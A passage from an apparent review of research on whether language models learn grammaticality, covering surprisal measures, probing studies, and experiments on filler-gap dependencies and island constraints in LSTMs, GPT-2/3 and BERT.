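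They took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending in four ways. One new ending was also acceptable but less frequent ("cold beer"). The other three were ungrammatical ("water cold"), pragmatically odd ("cold tears") or semantically odd ("cold laptops"). They reasoned that if surprisal tracks grammar, the ungrammatical endings should raise it most.

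That did not happen in any of their eight models. The ungrammatical endings were more surprising than "cold beer", but in seven models they were statistically indistinguishable from the pragmatically odd endings, and in the eighth the pragmatically odd ones were more surprising. The semantically odd endings were more surprising than the ungrammatical ones in all eight.

This result is strong evidence against inferring ungrammaticality from high surprisal. It is much weaker evidence against using matched pairs, since the message-and-form account predicts the same result. "A glass of water cold" conveys the ordinary message about cold water with one error, whereas "a glass of cold laptops" correctly expresses a message that almost nobody has. Only the ungrammatical condition keeps the message constant, so only its difference in probability isolates the form.

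Leivada and colleagues reply that a model might give "water cold" a low probability simply because those words rarely appear in that order in its training data, without having learned anything about adjectives and nouns. This is harder to answer, because controlling the message doesn't rule it out. Test designers have to rule it out separately, for example with a 5-gram baseline.

### Sentence length and word frequency

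Extra words and rare words both lower a sentence's probability, whether or not it is grammatical. These effects largely cancel in a well-matched pair, but they matter when the sentences differ in length or vocabulary, or when a researcher scores sentences one at a time.

Lau, Clark and Lappin (2017), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, used language models' probabilities to predict how people rate sentences. According to *Frequency, Acceptability, and Selection* (2020), they collected ratings online and compared them with the scores of models ranging from simple word-sequence counters to neural networks, after adjusting for sentence length and word frequency. They took the fact that people's ratings are graded as a reason to think that knowledge of grammar is itself probabilistic. Their view ties probability to acceptability more directly than the message-and-form account,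 which treats a string as either grammatical or not and attributes much of the gradation to the message.

One simple correction for length is to divide the log probability by the number of tokens. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) also uses a gentler version, which divides by ((5 + length) / 6)^α, where the researcher chooses α. If α is 1, this version divides the log probability of a 25-token sentence by 5 instead of 25.

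Another correction, the syntactic log-odds ratio or SLOR, takes out word frequency as well:

SLOR(s) = [log P(s) − Σ log P(w)] / length

P(w) is the probability of a word without any context. If the total surprisal of the words based on their frequencies alone were 61 bits for "The ancient crustaceans expired" and 51 for "Snails died the old", the SLOR scores of these four-word sentences would be (61 − 55) / 4 = 1.5 and (51 − 49) / 4 = 0.5, so the grammatical sentence would score higher. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues show that SLOR measures the average association between each word and the words before it, or how much the context helps to predict the word.

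The evidence for SLOR is mixed. Lau and colleagues found it the best predictor of people's ratings, but *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) found that it did poorly with a different set of models. When Hu, Wilcox and colleagues compared five scores, SLOR and the per-token average were best at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences that weren't paired, but neither exceeded an AUC of 0.75. If their account is right, no correction for length and frequency could fully separate the two, because a message can be improbable even when it is short and uses common words.

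Word frequency and length matter less in tightly matched sentences. Leivada and colleagues found that the frequency of the final noun didn't significantly predict the surprisal differences in any of their eight models, though its length in syllables had a significant effect in four.

Text before the sentence can also change the result. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) put other sentences in front of test pairs. Ungrammatical sentences made models worse at choosing the right sentence in a pair, and accuracy fell further as the researchers added more of them. Unrelated sentences from Wikipedia had no significant effect, regardless of the length of the added text.

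### Asking the model directly

Linguists usually ask people whether a sentence is acceptable. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three language models this too. The models often got the answer wrong, gave different answers to the same question, and were biased towards "yes".

In 2024 a group led by Jennifer Hu replied by writing matched counterparts for the same sentences and comparing the models' probabilities for each pair instead of their answers. By this measure, the models' preferences agreed with human judgments. Leivada, Günther and Dentella answered that this held people and models to different standards, because people can judge a sentence on its own, and a model that needs a comparison sentence to do so is already unlike them.

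Hu, Wilcox and colleagues reply that a fair test has to suit the test-taker. A model trained on text that never contained the word "grammatical" could know as much about sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities they assign. The answers were generally worse than the probabilities, and the two agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that a bad answer can't establish that a model lacks the knowledge.

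Researchers also disagree about how to test people fairly. Goldberg and colleagues found in 2025 that when people couldn't reread the test sentences, their accuracy fell and the gap between people and models closed. Leivada and colleagues object that preventing rereading gives the models an unfair advantage, because it makes people rely on a limited memory in a way that models don't have to.

The case for testing grammar with probabilities instead of asking the model seems to me stronger only when the model answers wrongly. A wrong answer has too many possible causes to count as evidence of missing grammar. But Hu and Levy's argument doesn't make a right answer worthless, and asking may be the only method available for many commercial models, whose developers don't give full access to the probabilities.

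### Looking inside the model

A model's output probabilities reflect grammar along with everything else that makes a string likely, but its internal states might represent grammar separately. As a model processes a sentence, each layer computes a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token. Researchers can train a classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the sentence from these vectors. They keep the probe simple because a powerful one might learn the grammar on its own from the labeled examples.

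In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) used one of the simplest possible probes. They subtracted the average vector of the ungrammatical sentences from that of the grammatical sentences to get a direction, θ. The probe classifies a new sentence with vector x as grammatical if θ · x is above zero.

They built this probe from example sentences in linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on all 67 sets in BLiMP, using 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. A probe succeeded on a set if it was significantly more accurate than probes built from shuffled labels and beat them by at least five percentage points. The success rate ranged from 13.4% of the sets in the smallest model to 94.0% in the largest. This criterion is fairly lenient, though, since even in the five models with the strongest signals, the successful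 probes classified only about 67% of English sentences correctly.

Li and Kim then checked whether the probe was tracking probability. They built probes from the least probable fifth of the grammatical sentences and the most probable fifth of the ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would prefer ungrammatical sentences. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model. Plausibility mattered a little more. Probes built on grammar succeeded 11.2% of the time on contrasts such as plausible against implausible events, compared with 55.9% on other grammatical contrasts. When Li and Kim removed the part of θ that grammar shared with these other properties, the probes worked about as well as before.

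Wang and colleagues reached a similar result by a different route. They took 50,000 sentences from news and books and made bad copies by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five words in a row. A probe trained only on this crude damage did better than probability on BLiMP overall, and worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones. Its scores correlated only weakly with probability on BLiMP, at between 0.23 and 0.31. Their results for the constructions that matter most here, as ranges across six models, are these:

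| BLiMP category | Pairs correct, probability | Pairs correct, probe | AUC unpaired, probability | AUC unpaired, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | 98–99% | 90–98% | 0.65–0.69 | 0.78–0.93 |
| Structural conditions on reflexives | 78–81% | 75–87% | 0.58–0.62 | 0.65–0.77 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 67–78% | 76–87% | 0.54–0.60 | 0.67–0.75 |
| Islands | 64–72% | 70–80% | 0.55–0.62 | 0.63–0.73 |

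In the row for reflexive agreement, the same probabilities are almost perfect on pairs but poor at sorting single sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The probe's advantage is largest on unpaired sentences, where the message interferes most with using probability to judge grammaticality.

These results bear on an objection by Katzir (2023), who wrote that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models. Both studies found something in the models that tracks grammaticality and isn't just probability. But neither study changed the models' vectors to see whether their behaviour changed too, so we don't know whether the models use the directions found in those vectors. Li and Kim suggest that some of this grammatical information may never reach the output probabilities. They also note that pretraining text may include papers about grammaticality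 and language lessons, so a model could have learned the distinction partly from people discussing it.

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) give a further reason for caution in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*. They used three syntax probes to try to recover, from a model's vectors, which words in a sentence depend on which. They then tested whether models whose vectors allowed better recovery scored higher on BLiMP. They also used a control probe, which recovered similarities in word meaning, to check for the general quality of the vectors.

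Across 32 models, how well a probe recovered syntax from a model didn't reliably predict the model's BLiMP score. The best of the three probes explained about 5% of the variation in overall scores, which wasn't statistically significant, and none explained any of the variation on filler-gap dependencies. Two of the probes did explain 27% and 36% of the variation on agreement between a reflexive and its antecedent. Agarwal and colleagues don't trust this result much, because the control probe, which had nothing to do with syntax, predicted scores on irregular word forms. They also looked at individual sentences from four hard tests of agreement and filler-gap dependencies. In three of the four tests, for most models, the probe's success at finding the crucial link between two words matched the model's success on the sentence pair only 40–60% of the time.

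Probes find syntactic information easily. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of 147 probing studies, reports that they find it at similar rates across different kinds of grammatical phenomena. But Agarwal and colleagues' result suggests that the amount a probe can find is a poor predictor of how well a model will do on a test. They acknowledge that their probes recover only structure stored in a linear form, so a model might use syntax that the probes missed.

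The result doesn't contradict Li and Kim's, since a model could distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences without storing a tree that a linear probe can read. Li and Kim say that nobody has yet connected the two, and that they don't know how a model makes the distinction. Until someone finds the connection, Agarwal and colleagues would rather judge a model's syntax by its scores on tests like BLiMP than by probing it.

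## Evidence that models link fillers to gaps

Most of the behavioural evidence on fillers and gaps comes from an experimental design that Wilcox and colleagues introduced in 2018. Ordinary minimal pairs work badly for this dependency. "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise" and "I know that the lion devoured at sunrise" differ in one word, but "that" is much more common than "what" after "I know", which raises the probability of the ungrammatical sentence. Comparing "devoured at sunrise" with "devoured a gazelle at sunrise" is no better, because the second is two words longer.

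Wilcox and colleagues borrowed a solution from psycholinguistics. They wrote every test item in four versions, with the filler present or absent and the gap present or absent:

| | No gap | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | \*I know that the lion devoured at sunrise |
| Filler | \*I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | I know what the lion devoured at sunrise |

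The test clause comes after "I know" because a direct question such as "What did the lion devour?" adds "did" and changes the form of the verb, which would make the four versions less alike.

### The wh-licensing interaction

If a model has learned the dependency, "what" should have opposite effects in the two columns. When the object is present, "what" should raise the surprisal of the words that follow, because the filler still has no gap. When the object is missing, "what" should lower it, because the filler explains the gap. The wh-licensing interaction combines the two effects into one number:

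interaction = [S(what, no gap) − S(that, no gap)] − [S(what, gap) − S(that, gap)]

S is the surprisal of the same words, here "at sunrise", in each of the four versions. With invented surprisals, the calculation looks like this:

| Surprisal of "at sunrise", in bits (invented) | No gap | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| "that" | 9 | 16 |
| "what" | 11 | 12 |

The interaction is (11 − 9) − (12 − 16) = 2 + 4 = 6 bits.

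The subtraction removes any effect that "what" or a missing object has on its own. Suppose "what" made all later words 2 bits more surprising, and a missing object added 7 bits whatever came before it. The "what" row would then be 11 and 18, and the interaction would be (11 − 9) − (18 − 16) = 0, because the filler would not change how much surprisal a missing object adds. A positive interaction means the model's expectations about one end of the dependency depend on the other end.

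Wilcox and colleagues measured surprisal over two stretches of the sentence. The first was the material just after the gap or the filled object, where a gap should have its immediate effect. The second ran from the gap to the end of the embedded clause. They included it because an unused filler is not certain to be an error until the full stop, so the penalty may be spread over several words.

They asked only whether the models had learned any probabilistic link between fillers and gaps, and did not try to use the models to classify sentences as grammatical.

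### The 2018 experiments

Wilcox and colleagues tested two existing LSTMs. The larger one came from Google and was trained on about a billion words, mostly news. The smaller one was the English model that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. A 5-gram model served as the baseline. Wilcox and colleagues used only test verbs that they judged to require an object.

Their first experiment tested whether the models allowed gaps in different positions. Each of its 21 items had a gap in subject position ("I know who ____ showed the presentation to the visitors yesterday"), in object position, or after a preposition. The actual items also had a phrase such as "despite protocol" or "my brother said" between the filler and the clause. Without it, a subject gap would have put "who" right next to the verb, which is a rare sequence.

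Both LSTMs had a significant positive interaction for all three positions. Just after the gap, its size did not differ significantly between positions. Over the whole clause, the Google model's interaction was larger for subject gaps than for gaps in the other two positions, which fits the finding that people process clauses with subject gaps more easily. The 5-gram model's interaction was exactly zero everywhere, as expected given its short context.

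The next experiment added 3 to 12 words describing the subject, which separated the filler from the gap. For example, the friend in "I know what your friend gave ____ to Sam" could become a new friend from France who had arrived only the week before. The experiment again used 21 items, with gaps in either the direct object or recipient position. Across the combinations of model, gap position and measure, an average of 86.4% of the measured interactions were positive, compared with about half expected if the models had treated fillers and gaps as unrelated.

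The extra words made little difference. Length did not significantly predict the size of the Google model's interaction in any condition. For the Wikipedia model it did so only immediately after the gap, with a tiny effect. Most of the correlations were in the direction of a weaker link over longer distances, as in human readers.

A last experiment, with 21 more items, tested whether a filler that already had a gap would still license another. In "I know what ____ devoured ____ at sunrise", "what" already fills the subject gap, so it should no longer license the missing object. The interaction at the object gap was significantly smaller in these sentences than in "I know what the lion devoured ____ at sunrise", for both LSTMs and both measures. This result is harder to explain as a simple tendency to predict that something will be missing after "what", since that tendency would apply equally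 to the second gap.

### Complexity and position

Chowdhury and Zamparelli (2018) came to a more pessimistic conclusion in *RNN Simulations of Grammaticality Judgments on Long-distance Dependencies*. They trained an LSTM on about 136 million words, mostly from Wikipedia, and tested it on sentences generated from templates. Their main score was the total surprisal of the sentence, calculated with natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.

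In one task, the model scored five or six endings to the same sentence, with lower scores being better. "What should Mary discuss?" scored 29.14, "What should Mary discuss it?" 32.79 and "What should Mary discuss this candidate?" 42.37. The model gave the best score to a correct ending in 91.45% of 14,520 cases.

That figure combines 99.1% accuracy on the wh-questions with only 60.7% on the statements, where any ending *with* an object was correct ("The professor has said that Mary should consider it"). Whole-sentence scoring favours short sentences, and the shortest ending was always correct in the questions and always wrong in the statements. A model that always chose the shortest ending would get 100% on the questions and 0% on the statements, so the 60.7% is the more informative result. Chowdhury and Zamparelli suggest that the difference also arises because it is easier to imagine an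 intransitive use of a verb than to make sense of an extra object.

The size of the other effects worried them. "What should Mary discuss?" scored within 4 units of the ungrammatical version with "it", but more than 20 units away from the grammatical "What has she said that Mary should discuss?" Longer and more deeply embedded sentences scored worse whether or not they were grammatical.

Their strongest evidence came from islands. They compared "Who did John see the person that dated?", where the gap is inside a relative clause, with the yes/no question "Did John see the person that dated Mary?" and the statement "John saw the person that dated Mary". The average scores were 59.11, 54.35 and 43.95, where higher is worse. The yes/no question has no gap and can't violate an island, yet its score was closer to the island violation's than to the statement's. The wh-question scored worse than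 its yes/no counterpart by 4.76 when the gap was in the relative clause and by 5.45 when it was in an ordinary object, so the island seems to have added no penalty.

Perplexity was also higher when complex phrases came at the start of a sentence than at the end, at 154.79 for sentences with complex subjects and 99.70 for those with complex objects. Chowdhury and Zamparelli concluded that the model was responding to "the cumulative effect of increasing syntactic complexity, plus position", and doubted that it had any abstract notion of grammaticality.

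Wilcox and colleagues replied that the experimental design caused the difference between the two studies. They said Chowdhury and Zamparelli had used the probability of a question mark as a stand-in for the expectation of a gap, and had generated their sentences from templates instead of writing them by hand. Chowdhury and Zamparelli did track the question mark in the task with different endings, but the island result that led to their conclusion came from whole-sentence scores.

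In a later reply, *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (*Linguistic Inquiry*, 2024), Wilcox and colleagues object to equating the probability of a whole sentence with its grammaticality. They argue that a model could have learned the right generalization about islands and also a separate, possibly mistaken, one about yes/no questions.

The island task included only two of the four versions in the two-by-two design: sentences with both a filler and a gap, and sentences with neither. Without the other two, nobody can tell how much the filler changed the model's expectation of the gap. The 20-unit penalty for embedding is also not evidence against a link between filler and gap, because an embedded question expresses a different and rarer message. Chowdhury and Zamparelli showed that whole-sentence scores mostly reflect things other than grammar, and they acknowledge that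 the most obvious measures may not be the right ones.

### Splitting the interaction in two

In *How well do LSTM language models learn filler-gap dependencies?* (2022), Ozaki, Yurovsky and Levin pointed out that a model can get a high value on the 2018 interaction after learning only half of the dependency. For example, "what" might have no effect when the object is present, so that both surprisals in the first column of the invented table are 9. If the surprisals at the gap are 18 after "that" and 12 after "what", the interaction is (9 − 9) − (12 − 18) = 6 bits, as before. But this model has learned only that gaps need fillers, not that fillers need gaps.

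Ozaki and colleagues proposed a stricter criterion, which they call a flip. "What" has to raise surprisal when there is no gap and lower it when there is one. They applied this to the 2018 data, but measured the effect of a filled object at the object itself ("a gazelle"), where the surprise may come. Wilcox and colleagues had measured it at the words after the object ("at sunrise"). With this change, both LSTMs passed for all three gap positions, so the models had done better than the original paper could show.

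The same models mostly failed when Ozaki and colleagues used the average surprisal over the whole clause. Only the Google model showed the flip, and only for subject gaps. Ozaki and colleagues think that longer stretches of text add more effects of word frequency and meaning, a problem that also affects whole-sentence scores.

The 2024 paper reports the two halves separately, as wh-effects. Each is the surprisal of some words after "what" minus the surprisal of the same words after "that":

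- wh-effect with a gap = S("yesterday" after "what the lion devoured") − S("yesterday" after "that the lion devoured")
- wh-effect without a gap = S("the gazelle" after "what the lion devoured") − S("the gazelle" after "that the lion devoured")

The effect should be negative with a gap and positive without one. Wilcox and colleagues also explain why one should be larger. Directly after "devoured", the word "yesterday" is possible only if the object has been displaced, so they call it a gap-requiring word. Under two conditions, the ratio of that word's probabilities in the two contexts equals the ratio of the probabilities of a filler-gap construction:

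P(gap | what) / P(gap | that) = P("yesterday" | what) / P("yesterday" | that)

The equation is exact if "yesterday" cannot appear there without a gap and if, given a gap, it is equally likely in both contexts. Neither condition will hold perfectly, so the equation is an approximation. Suppose a model gives "yesterday" a probability of 1/8 after "what the lion devoured" and 1/128 after "that the lion devoured". The surprisals are then 3 and 7 bits, so the wh-effect is −4 bits, and the model in effect treats a gap as about 16 times as likely after "what" as after "that".

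Since English doesn't allow the gap after "that", a more negative effect is always closer to the grammar. This isn't true of the effect without a gap, because the filler's gap might still come later. A good model should therefore assign "the gazelle" a somewhat lower probability but not rule it out. A weak effect there doesn't prove that the model has failed to learn the rule, although a strong one is evidence that it predicted a gap.

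### Position, structure and distance

The 2024 paper retested the two LSTMs from 2018 and also tested GPT-2 and its much larger successor GPT-3, a transformer trained on roughly 114 billion words. On 63 items with gaps in subject, object and prepositional positions, all four models had a significant interaction, but a 5-gram model did not. For subject gaps, the wh-effect was about 4 bits, or roughly 25–40% of the average surprisal of a word in the neighbouring parts of the sentence. The effects without a gap were smaller, as expected.

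Wilcox and colleagues checked whether the models were simply reproducing how often gaps occur in each position. They counted 21,041 subject gaps, 11,657 object gaps and 5,179 gaps after prepositions in a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text. Yet GPT-2 and both LSTMs had their strongest effects for object gaps, and only GPT-3 came close to the order in the corpus. They take this as a sign that the models generalize beyond the statistics of the training text. The evidence is fairly indirect, since three of the four models learned from text of other kinds.

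A model could still do well on all of this with a simple rule about word order, such as "after a filler, expect a gap somewhere later". English requires more than that. To a first approximation the filler has to c-command the gap, and 45 items tested this with pairs built like these:

- The fact that Ann knows who the witness surprised ____ with his story surprised the jury during the trial.
- \*The fact that Ann knows who the witness shocked the jury with his story surprised ____ during the trial.

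"Who" belongs to the clause about the witness and c-commands only what is inside it. The gap after the main verb "surprised" is outside that clause, so "who" can't license the gap even though it comes earlier in the sentence, and the wh-effects should fall to about zero.

The effects shrank significantly in all four neural models, but unevenly. GPT-2 and the Google LSTM had effects indistinguishable from zero at the illicit gap, as the grammar requires. GPT-3's reduction came mostly from sentences without a gap, which a single interaction score would have hidden. Wilcox and colleagues say its behaviour at the gap was not consistent with the correct generalization.

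The illicit gaps are also further from the filler than the licit ones, so the models may have failed to retain "who" over the longer distance. To control for this, Wilcox and colleagues wrote 54 items in which the filler is licitly linked to the gap across two to five layers of embedded clauses. The longest were like "I know who the judge said the nurse thought the cook believed the guard claimed the duke insulted ____ at dinner". Such sentences are very rare. A collection of about 100,000 sentences of child-directed speech has only nine with four layers of embedding.

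All four models still had a significant interaction at every depth. But the link weakened with distance, and it weakened sooner in the transformers:

| Model | Added layers before the interaction shrank significantly | Depths with no reliable wh-effect at the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Google LSTM | 3 | none |
| Wikipedia LSTM | 2 | none |
| GPT-2 | 1 | 5 layers |
| GPT-3 | 1 | 4 and 5 layers |

At those depths, the positive interactions for GPT-2 and GPT-3 came from the other half of the measure, the increase in surprisal at an object when "who" appeared earlier in the sentence.

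To separate structure from distance, Wilcox and colleagues analysed the two experiments together. The wrong structural position reduced the effects more than additional layers of embedding did for the two LSTMs and GPT-2, but not for GPT-3. This is decent evidence that the first three models had learned something about structure. There is little evidence that GPT-3 had, although it was trained on far more text than the others.

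Wilcox and colleagues suggest that the design of LSTMs makes them better models of human competence, at least for this dependency. But they compared two models of each kind, trained on different texts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the design. GPT-3's trouble at four layers of embedding is also weak evidence about later transformers, since the model dates from 2020.

### Agreement across a gap

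A filler can determine verb agreement as well as whether there is a gap. In "It was the lawyers who I think you said were upset", the missing subject of "were upset" is "the lawyers", so the verb has to be plural even though "I think you said" comes in between. Da Costa and Chaves (2020), in *Assessing the ability of Transformer-based Neural Models to represent structurally unbounded dependencies*, argue that nobody can claim a model has learned filler-gap dependencies until it has also learned this kind of agreement.

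They wrote 20 items, each with singular and plural nouns, singular and plural verbs, and one to four levels of embedding, for a total of 320 sentences. They then compared the surprisal of "was" and "were". The two LSTMs from the Wilcox experiments generally failed to give the agreeing verb the lower surprisal. Rewriting the items as embedded questions ("Someone wondered which lawyers I think you said were") did not help.

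The transformers varied widely. Transformer-XL, which is designed to use especially long stretches of earlier text, was only marginally better than the LSTMs at agreement. It also did badly when Da Costa and Chaves tested it without agreement, in a two-by-two design with questions such as "What did we talk about at the party?" and "Did we talk about it at the party?" Even at the shallowest level, the model's surprisal after the gap was lower for the ungrammatical "Did we talk about at the party?" than for the grammatical wh-question. At the deeper levels, none of the four versions differed significantly.

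BERT, the fill-in-the-blank transformer, did much better. In sentences beginning "It was the lawyers who", it gave the agreeing verb a lower surprisal at all four levels, and in embedded questions it did so at all but the deepest. Da Costa and Chaves tested whether BERT was just matching the verb to a noun at the start by putting a pronoun where the gap should be, as in "It was the boys who I think she were lost". The pattern reversed, which suggests that BERT stopped linking the verb to "the boys" once the verb had its own subject.

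BERT's success on gaps without agreement depended on which word was measured. It came close to the expected pattern when the blank was the "at" of "at the party", but the pattern was essentially reversed when the blank was an adverb at the end of the sentence, as in "What did we talk about yesterday?" Da Costa and Chaves call BERT's handling of the dependency brittle. XLNet, another transformer that uses context on both sides, showed no clear evidence of sensitivity to the dependency.

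Models with different designs, training texts and scoring methods aren't directly comparable. A model that fails on agreement might still correctly expect a gap after "who" and only fail to track whether "who" refers to one lawyer or several. The agreement results are therefore compatible with the positive wh-licensing interactions in the same LSTMs, but they show that the models' link between filler and gap carried less information than a speaker's does.

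Chaves, in *What Don't RNN Language Models Learn About Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, went further that same year and conjectured that the two LSTMs had learned surface regularities of their training text instead of an abstract rule. Much of the evidence comes from sentences in which gaps are acceptable in places that normally count as islands. In one set, the interaction was positive for both models but only about 1.5 bits, compared with about 4 in simple sentences like the one about the lion. In the Google model, the interaction came entirely from the sentences with a gap, and "which" had no reliable effect when the object was present.

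## Island constraints and their exceptions

Researchers test whether a model has learned that a gap normally can't be inside an island by comparing the wh-licensing interaction in two sets of sentences, one with the gap in a permitted position and one with the gap inside an island, that are otherwise as similar as possible. If the model has learned the constraint, an earlier "what" should do little to make a gap inside the island less surprising, so the interaction should be smaller there.

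Researchers must choose how much smaller the interaction has to be inside an island for a model to pass. In 2018 Wilcox and colleagues accepted any statistically significant reduction, although an interaction of zero would have been stronger evidence. They did so because people don't reject every island gap outright, and because readers' expectation of a gap weakens inside an island without always disappearing. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) shows how much this choice affects the results. When a reduction was enough, a recurrent network (the family that includes LSTMs) appeared to respect islands in every construction whose basic dependency it had learned. When the filler had to have no effect inside the island, the same network passed on none of them. In most of the results below, a "pass" therefore means that the link between filler and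 gap got weaker, often without disappearing.

### The four islands of 2018

Wilcox and colleagues tested the Google and Wikipedia LSTMs on four kinds of island, with 20 to 24 items for each. Each item has the usual four versions. The table gives only the version with both a filler and a gap, slightly reworded in places.

| Island | Gap in a permitted position | Gap inside the island | Google LSTM | Wikipedia LSTM |
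|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wh-island | I know what Alex said that your friend devoured ____ at the party | \*I know what Alex said whether your friend devoured ____ at the party | Smaller interaction | Smaller, but not significantly |
| Adjunct | I know what the librarian with dark blue glasses placed ____ on the wrong shelf | \*I know what the customer got angry after the librarian placed ____ on the wrong shelf | Smaller | Smaller |
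| Complex noun phrase | I know what the family bought ____ last year | \*I know who the family bought the painting that depicted ____ last year | Smaller | Smaller |
| Subject | I know what ____ fetched a high price at auction | \*I know who the painting by ____ fetched a high price at auction | No difference | Smaller, but for the wrong reason |

Adjunct clauses, which are optional clauses that add information such as a time ("after the librarian placed…"), gave the clearest result. Both models had a significantly smaller interaction in these clauses, whether the clause came at the end of the sentence or before the main verb, and whether Wilcox and colleagues measured just after the gap or over the whole clause.

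Wh-islands are embedded questions, here clauses beginning with "whether". The Google model's interaction was similar for clauses with "that" and clauses with no introductory word ("what Alex said your friend devoured"), and smaller only for "whether". The Wikipedia model's interaction was significantly smaller for "whether" than for no introductory word, but the difference between "whether" and "that" just missed significance (p = 0.071 after the gap and 0.052 over the whole clause). Wilcox and colleagues describe this as gradient learning in their results but as a failure in their conclusion.

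A complex noun phrase is a noun with a clause attached, such as "the painting that depicted…". The researchers tested relative clauses with "that" and with "which", attached to the object or to the subject. Seven of the eight comparisons across the two models showed a significant reduction, and the exception was the Google model on "that" clauses inside a subject. The words after the gap differed between versions, so the researchers could measure only over the whole clause. *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* (2019) explains that this measure is weaker because it also picks up the expectation of a gap *after* the island, where a gap may be grammatical.

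Both models failed on subject islands. English allows the gap in "by ____" when the phrase is inside an object, as in "I know who the family bought the painting by ____ last year", but not when it is inside a subject. The interaction should therefore shrink only in subjects. It didn't shrink in either position for the Google model, and it shrank in both for the Wikipedia model. If the test had included only the subject sentences, the Wikipedia model would have appeared to have learned the constraint.

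### Constraint or difficulty?

Islands are usually syntactically complex, and a model might lose track of a filler in any complex sentence. Chowdhury and Zamparelli explained similar results this way. The wh-island sentences are partial evidence against this explanation, since a clause with "whether" is no more complex than one with "that". *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (Wilcox, Levy and Futrell, 2019) added two further controls using the same two LSTMs.

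To test whether depth alone weakened the interaction, they put up to four clauses like "the butler said" between filler and gap. The Google model's interaction did not shrink significantly at any depth, though it did shrink significantly in the later experiment with up to five layers. The Wikipedia model's interaction shrank with three or four added clauses for object gaps, and with two or more for gaps after a preposition. Both models still had a significant interaction at every depth. General complexity seems unlikely to explain why a single adjunct clause weakened the Google model's interaction, since four ordinary embedded clauses did not.

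The other control used an expectation unrelated to gaps. After "The actress said that they insulted", "her friends" should be less surprising to a model than "his friends". If islands block all information from earlier in the sentence, this preference should shrink in "The actress said whether they insulted her friends". Wilcox and colleagues wrote 30 such sentences for each of six islands and found that the preference did not shrink for any island in either model. The control also addresses a flaw in the wh-island items, since the phrase "said whether" is odd in its own right but did not disturb the gender expectation.

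This rules out the idea that a model loses track of everything before an island, but it doesn't show that gender and gaps are equally easy to keep track of. "Actress" makes "her" more likely almost anywhere later in the sentence, and "his" is never ungrammatical, since it could refer to someone else. The expectation of a gap, by contrast, has to be satisfied once, at a particular place, by a missing word.

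The 2019 experiments also covered three more islands, and Wilcox and colleagues retested them in their 2024 paper along with GPT-2 and GPT-3:

| Island | Gap inside the island (2019 items) | Reduced in 2019 | Reduced in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | \*I know what the man bought the painting and ____ at the antique shop | Both LSTMs | All four models |
| Left branch | \*I know what color you bought ____ car last week | Both LSTMs | All but GPT-2 |
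| Sentential subject | \*I know who for the seniors to defeat ____ will be trivial | Neither LSTM | Google LSTM and GPT-3 |

In 2024, all four models also had smaller effects for adjuncts and complex noun phrases, again with no loss of gender expectation. Coordination reduced the effects more than any other island, although in 2019 the Google model's interaction for coordination was still significantly above zero.

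The same trained Google LSTM failed on sentential subjects in the 2019 paper and passed, at p < 0.05, in the 2024 paper. Only the test differed, because the 2024 paper added items and measured the effect in a different way. A test of a single island with a couple of dozen items can evidently produce either result.

The island counts also need careful interpretation, because the test for subject islands changed between the 2018 and 2019 papers. The 2019 paper credits the Wikipedia model with six of seven islands and the Google model with five. The Wikipedia model's six include subject islands, which it failed in 2018, but the 2019 item was "I know who the painting that depicted ____ fetched a high price". The 2018 paper classed that sentence type as a complex noun phrase, and the results for it are the same in both papers. Neither model has passed the contrast between "the painting by ____"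 as subject and as object.

### After the island

People stop expecting a gap when they read an island, then expect one again after it. "I know who the count that insulted the hostess talked with ____ yesterday" is grammatical because its gap comes after the relative clause. A model that failed to retain "who" would show a reduced filler-gap interaction inside the island, as if it had learned the constraint, but the interaction would also be reduced after the island.

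Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019), in *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models*, tested this by measuring wh-effects in the two LSTMs and a transformer, Transformer-XL, with 100 sentences per condition sampled from templates. In all three models, the effect was much weaker at a gap inside an adjunct or a relative clause than at an ordinary gap. It recovered significantly after the end of a relative clause in all three, but after an adjunct only in the Google model. In that model, the lack of a filler added about 1 bit of surprisal at a gap inside an island and 2 to 5 bits at a grammatical gap after the island.

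The recovery was partial in every model, since the effect after an island stayed significantly below the effect in a sentence with no island. The other half of the dependency, the extra surprisal when an object fills the expected gap, recovered significantly only in the Google model after relative clauses. So the Google model suspended its expectation of a gap and then restored some of it, which forgetting alone can't explain. The evidence is weaker for the Wikipedia LSTM and the transformer.

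If a model treats islands as closed to fillers, a gap inside an island shouldn't satisfy the filler, and the model should still expect a gap later. Wilcox and colleagues compared "I know who ____ talked very loudly with ____ on the balcony", where the subject gap satisfies "who", with sentences like "I know who, after insulting ____, the count talked loudly with ____ on the balcony", where the first gap is inside an island. In both LSTMs, "who" raised the expectation of the second gap significantly more when the first gap was inside an island. Transformer-XL showed this difference only for relative clauses.

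Many speakers would accept the sentence about insulting, which has the form of a parasitic gap. The count insulted someone and then talked with the same person, so one filler goes with both gaps.

### Gaps that rescue other gaps

Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, accept that models do well on simple fillers, gaps and islands. They object that the real knowledge is more intricate, and give pairs like these:

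- \*I know who John's talking to ____ is going to annoy you soon.
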